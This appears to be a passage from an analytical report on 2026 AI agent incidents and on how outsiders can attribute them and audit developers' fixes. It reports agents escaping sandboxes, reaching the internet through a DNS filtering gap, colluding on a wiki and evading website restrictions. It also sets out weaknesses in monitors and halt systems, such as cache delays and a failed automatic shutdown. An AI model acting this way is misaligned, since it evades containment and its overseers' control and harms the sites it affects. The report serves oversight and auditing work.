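The same researchers found 899 requests to Canada's national archives, 13 of which carried attack code. The methods and timing resembled those in the OpenAI cases, but the researchers had less evidence linking these requests to OpenAI and did not confidently attribute them to the company.

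The names agents gave on the wiki happened to be right, but agents can also be wrong about their own identity. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that searched a Chinese map service in September and October. Some called themselves Claude, but the authors think they were probably mistaken. The agents' code ran on Tencent's cloud, in a setup consistent with that of Tencent's own AI team, which was better evidence of their identity than the name.

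Attribution will get harder as more developers' agents leave similar traces. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a set of newspaper searches from October for which the model and operator are unknown. It also lists a case in which models from three other developers tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs.

Victims face the same problem when they write about an incident. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published a list of edits it had found in its own records. It wrote that it believed OpenAI had operated the agents that made them, and that the agents' traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May (Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026)). It also found failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool it hosts, but no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. This is a good model for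 a victim's report, because readers can see which statements come from logs and which are inferences. The headline of Greig (2026), *Wikimedia Foundation*, dropped the qualification and attributed the activity to OpenAI's agents.

### How complete voluntary disclosure has been

OpenAI's voluntary disclosures look fairly complete for the Hugging Face intrusion but poor for milder incidents. The public traces do not contradict its statement that the intrusion was the most severe case it had found (IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026)). However, OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after outsiders had published it.

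The omission made the number of incidents look smaller, and it left readers of OpenAI's August report with no way to know that agents also colluded when nobody had asked them to hack anything. The report blamed much of the Hugging Face agents' behaviour on impossible hacking tasks, but the wiki agents colluded while doing ordinary web searches. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) rightly argues that this made the wiki important evidence. He also argues that developers should no longer decide for themselves whether to disclose such events.

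In OpenAI's defence, its private notifications may have been more complete than its public disclosures. By late September it had notified more than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies (Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*). Many of the cases may not have warranted a separate public report.

A dated list of these organisations would allow a rough test of OpenAI's search. If outsiders independently traced OpenAI's agents to 40 sites, and 36 were already on the list, that would suggest OpenAI had found about 90% of the affected sites. The estimate would probably be too high, because both sides find conspicuous activity more easily. It would also reveal little about breaches of private servers, which may leave no public trace.

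Officials may eventually make a better comparison. According to The Next Web, fifteen state attorneys general have ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the Hugging Face incident, including notes that its agents left for later versions of themselves. If the order covers only that incident, OpenAI might not have to keep the records of the wiki agents.

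## Verifying that the promised fixes were made

Public traces can show what agents did to other people's systems, but not whether the developer has since fixed its own. OpenAI and Anthropic both published long lists of fixes after their breaches, and outsiders have mostly had to trust that the fixes were made. To check a fix, a reader first has to restate the promise as a claim that could turn out to be false.

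### Turning a promise into a claim

A checkable claim specifies the systems it covers, the condition they are in and the date from which it holds, so an auditor knows which record would disprove it. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that it was "ramping up" chain-of-thought monitoring, with the goal of covering every workload in which a model has tools, but no record could disprove a goal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, is more useful because it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor can restate this as "since 18 August, no such run has started without a working monitor", which a single unmonitored run would disprove.

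An auditor could also compare OpenAI's computing records with the estimate in its 18 August post that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. If the records showed an increase of only 5%, the auditor would have good reason to look for unmonitored runs, although OpenAI says the increase varies a lot between workloads.

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it "now" required stronger sandboxes for code that models write, and on 26 August it wrote that it was still implementing more isolated ones. Both statements can be true, because a company can adopt a rule before its systems meet it. OpenAI kept many workloads paused until they met the new standard, so the best evidence of compliance would be a dated list of the workloads that restarted and the tests each one passed.

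Promises about alignment are the hardest to check. OpenAI promised to reward models for recognising a broken task or stopping safely, and to train them to distrust unauthorised instructions. It could do all of this training without changing how the models behave, so a check should measure the resulting behaviour, for example by comparing how often a new model and an older one stop on the same test of impossible tasks. In September, Anthropic added a misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. An auditor would also want a version of the task that the model's trainers had never seen.

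The table covers the main promises and what had become public about them by early December.

| Promise | Date | Evidence since | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: high-risk workloads have no direct or indirect route to the internet | 26 August | An agent in training got out on 20 September; OpenAI described a new offline environment on 23 October | None known |
| OpenAI: monitors cover all training and evaluation with tools, for models at Sol's level or above | 18 August | A monitor caught the breach of 20 September | Partial: METR and Redwood Research staff tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities |
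| OpenAI: responders can halt evaluations quickly | 26 August | An automatic shutdown failed on 20 September; OpenAI announced a new halt system on 9 November | None known |
| OpenAI: models stop safely and distrust unauthorised instructions | 26 August | OpenAI gave up on the model involved in September and planned a fresh training run | None yet; Transluce agreed in November to assess OpenAI's alignment tests |
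| OpenAI: clear rules on who escalates an alert and who can stop a run | 26 August | A person acknowledged the September alert in three minutes, but the run continued for hours | None known |
| Anthropic: outside partners follow new rules on sandboxes, prompts and monitoring | 31 August | Anthropic resumed outside tests under the rules | None known |
| Anthropic: more thorough monitoring | 31 August | Anthropic replayed three incidents, and its offline monitor missed one | None known |
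| Anthropic: internal evaluations have no access to the live internet | By October | Anthropic's own statement | None known; METR's team at Anthropic may be able to check |

Two bodies inside OpenAI reviewed its remediation work: the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company safety leaders, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI describes the committee's oversight as independent, but the committee belongs to the organisation that made the promises, though it may well be tough on management. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI identify what to change, which is different from checking later whether OpenAI made the changes.

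Outsiders can check some promises without special access. OpenAI said in August that it would explain its monitoring in a later post, and its *Safety* news page lists a post on detecting misalignment, dated 29 October. Anthropic promised in September to publish findings about its models' behaviour regularly, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Once those criteria are public, anyone can check whether Anthropic publishes on time.

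### The research model that got out in September

On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its plan, an internal research model reached the internet during training. The model was doing a search task, and its traffic was supposed to go to a stored copy of the web, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It contacted a public chatbot through a gap it found in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

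A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, on a Sunday. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models, which it says lasted from 20 September to 1 October. However, its incident report says it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided on the wider pause, so other runs may have continued for a while. An auditor should ask when each run stopped.

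OpenAI made restarting conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and on doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, three weeks after the pause ended. The paper describes an offline training environment that OpenAI's strongest models had tried to break. The findings cover escaping hardened virtual machines, finding new paths to the internet, and communicating between isolated tasks. Agents had done all of these things in July, so the tests addressed the right problems. But the public could not judge the evidence until after OpenAI had relied on it to restart.

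### Whether the fixes failed

Containment failed again, although OpenAI had written in August that technical controls kept high-risk workloads off the internet, even by indirect routes. Either the controls did not work, or OpenAI had not yet applied them to this run, perhaps because it did not class a search task as high-risk. The settings for that run would show which explanation is right, and the remedy depends on the answer.

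Detection was much better than in July.

| Interval | July | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| From reaching the internet to an alert | 11 days 12 hours | At most 15 minutes |
| From the alert to stopping | 5 hours 34 minutes, when staff began stopping runs | About 2 hours 33 minutes |

The gap between 11 days and 15 minutes is too large to dismiss, though it comes from only two breaches. Extending chain-of-thought monitoring to more runs was a real fix, and it seems to have worked at least once.

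The response improved less. After the alert, the September run continued for about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule gives staff to dismiss a severe alert. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. OpenAI had also been building a system to end evaluations when nobody answers an alert, but it would not have helped here if acknowledging an alert counted as answering it.

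So the September breach shows both a failed fix and a successful one. It cannot show whether OpenAI's models were safer overall than in July, because better monitoring makes more breaches visible. The number of breaches a developer knows about is

known breaches = *N* × *a* × *s* × *d*

where *N* is the number of runs, *a* is the average number of escape attempts per run, *s* is the share of attempts that succeed and *d* is the share of successes that somebody detects. Alignment training should reduce *a*, containment should reduce *s*, and monitoring should increase *d*. The invented figures below show how all three can improve while the public record gets worse.

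| | Before the fixes | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Escape attempts | 1,000 | 500 |
| Successful escapes | 50 | 20 |
| Escapes detected | 5 | 18 |
| Escapes missed | 45 | 2 |

In this example, known breaches more than triple even though actual breaches fall by more than half. Someone who counted only disclosures would conclude that the fixes had failed.

A developer can count its runs directly, and firewall and sandbox logs record many failed attempts. The detection rate is harder to measure, but an auditor could estimate it by planting test breaches. With these figures for June and October, outsiders could tell which of OpenAI's fixes had worked. One breach and one alert are not enough to calculate any of the rates.

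### The safeguards of November

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a model needs a review before it moves to the next stage.

It is easier to check that a run is offline than that its traffic is properly filtered, because an auditor can look for any connection instead of judging whether the filter handled every request correctly. But the September run was also meant to be offline, so the auditor should test every service the environment uses, including routine ones such as address lookups. A job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news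 report. The auditor should test this shutdown first, because an automatic shutdown failed in September.

To check the continual containment tests, an auditor needs dates showing that OpenAI has tested each environment since last changing it. The auditor could also plant known flaws in a copy of the environment. If OpenAI's models found 16 out of 20, readers would have some idea of how far to trust a clean result. A human expert should choose some of the planted flaws, in case the testing models share blind spots with the models the environment is supposed to contain.

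OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the documents may not yet meet the standard used in aviation or nuclear power.

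The September breach shows how outsiders could use a safety case. OpenAI wrote that its safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held. The safety case also depended on an alert leading to a prompt stop, which OpenAI's summary does not mention. If OpenAI had published its assumptions before the run started, a critical reader could have asked about this gap then, without access to the company's systems.

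### A worked example: auditing the 35-second halt

OpenAI announced the halt system, called Control Room, on 9 November. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A monitor sends Control Room the identifier of a job that should stop. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which temporarily stores earlier permission checks. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default.

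This is a sensible design, but published descriptions differ on what the 35-second figure means, which makes the claim harder to audit. OpenAI's *Control Room* counts from "a decision to intervene", while 凤凰网 counts from when Control Room receives the instruction. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, calls the 35 seconds an objective. If a responder decides to stop a job at noon and takes two minutes to find it and send the order, the output might end at 12:02:35. That result would meet the claim as 凤凰网 describes it but miss OpenAI's version by two minutes.

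The end of the interval also needs a definition, because Control Room stops the model's output but a script that the agent has already started may keep running. In July, one script probably kept posting to the message board after its agent's transcript had ended. The auditor should time both the model's last output and the last action by anything the job started. The auditor should also check what happens when the order arrives during a long response, since the software checks permission when a job makes a new request.

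The descriptions also differ on which jobs Control Room covers. OpenAI says that it connects every research workload that runs a model. 凤凰网 reports that it covers all research jobs on frontier models and that OpenAI is extending it to others. The auditor can check the coverage by comparing Control Room's list with the records of the system that assigns jobs to computers, since every job that runs appears in those records.

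| Item | What the auditor needs to see | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the interval | Separate times for the alert, the decision, the order and its receipt | 35 seconds or less from the decision |
| End of the interval | Times of the last model output and the last action by any script | Output ends in time; a separate figure for scripts |
| Share of jobs covered | Control Room's list and the job-assignment records | No job missing from the list |
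| Number of drills | A log of every drill, including failures | At least 299 drills at random times, none too slow |
| Slowest result | The time for every drill, not an average | 35 seconds or less |
| Independent timing | A recorder that the auditor controls, inside the offline network | Times that match the company's log |

If 1% of halts took too long, 299 random drills would have only about a 5% chance of missing every slow one. If 20 drills found no slow halts, the true rate could still be almost 14% by the same 5% standard. At a minute each, 299 drills would take about five hours.

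Drills run at random times can miss the slowest case, because the delay comes from a cache. Suppose the cache keeps each permission for 30 seconds. An order that arrives just after a refresh waits almost the full 30 seconds, while one that arrives just before the next refresh takes effect almost at once. Twenty random drills would have only about a 49% chance of hitting the slowest second. An auditor who knows the refresh schedule can time a drill for that second.

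Some drills should halt a thousand or more jobs at once, since about 1,200 agents used the message board in July. Others should take place at night, or with Control Room switched off. At least some must begin with a planted alert, because the September shutdown failed somewhere between the alert and the stop. A drill that began with the halt order could pass every time despite that fault.

Suppose the auditor finds that Control Room lists 9,800 of 10,000 jobs, and that 297 of 299 drills finish within 35 seconds, with the slowest taking four minutes. Control Room could then halt about 97% of jobs within 35 seconds (0.98 × 297/299). The auditor should report that OpenAI's claim is false as stated but the system is still very useful. If an automatic halt had worked in September, it would have ended the breach in under 16 minutes instead of about 2 hours 48 minutes. Detecting the breach sooner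 would help much more than shortening the 35 seconds.

### Why few auditors come back

No outsider is publicly known to have done an audit like this one. The usual reason is that the investigation ends before there are fixes to check. For example, METR and Redwood Research published their report the same day that OpenAI published its plan.

Developers also have little to gain from a follow-up check. A company gets most of the credit for a fix when it announces it, and a follow-up can only confirm the announcement or embarrass the company. Outside investigators are few, and a new breach usually seems more urgent than an old one. Fixes also become outdated. An auditor who had spent September checking OpenAI's August network controls would have finished just as the company replaced them with an offline environment.

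Both developers have left room for more outside review. OpenAI wrote in August that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed, and in October its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger public institutions that would support independent assessments. Anthropic's eight-week agreement with METR can be extended if both sides agree, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. An extension could cover the fixes as well as the incidents.

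A better agreement would set the terms of the follow-up before the investigation begins, while the developer still wants the investigators' help. The developer would state its promises as dated, checkable claims, and the investigators would return after about three months and again after a year. They would choose which claims to test, run some drills without warning and have the right to publish whether each claim was met, partly met, not met or replaced. If the developer replaced a fix, it would have to tell the investigators and show that the new one did at least as much. The investigators would return early if there was another breach of the same kind.

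The NTSB, which investigates air accidents in the United States, keeps each of its safety recommendations open until it has judged the response, and it publishes the status of each one. It does this even though it cannot force anyone to adopt a recommendation. METR or a government body could keep a similar public list of AI developers' promises without new legal powers, starting with those made in August 2026.
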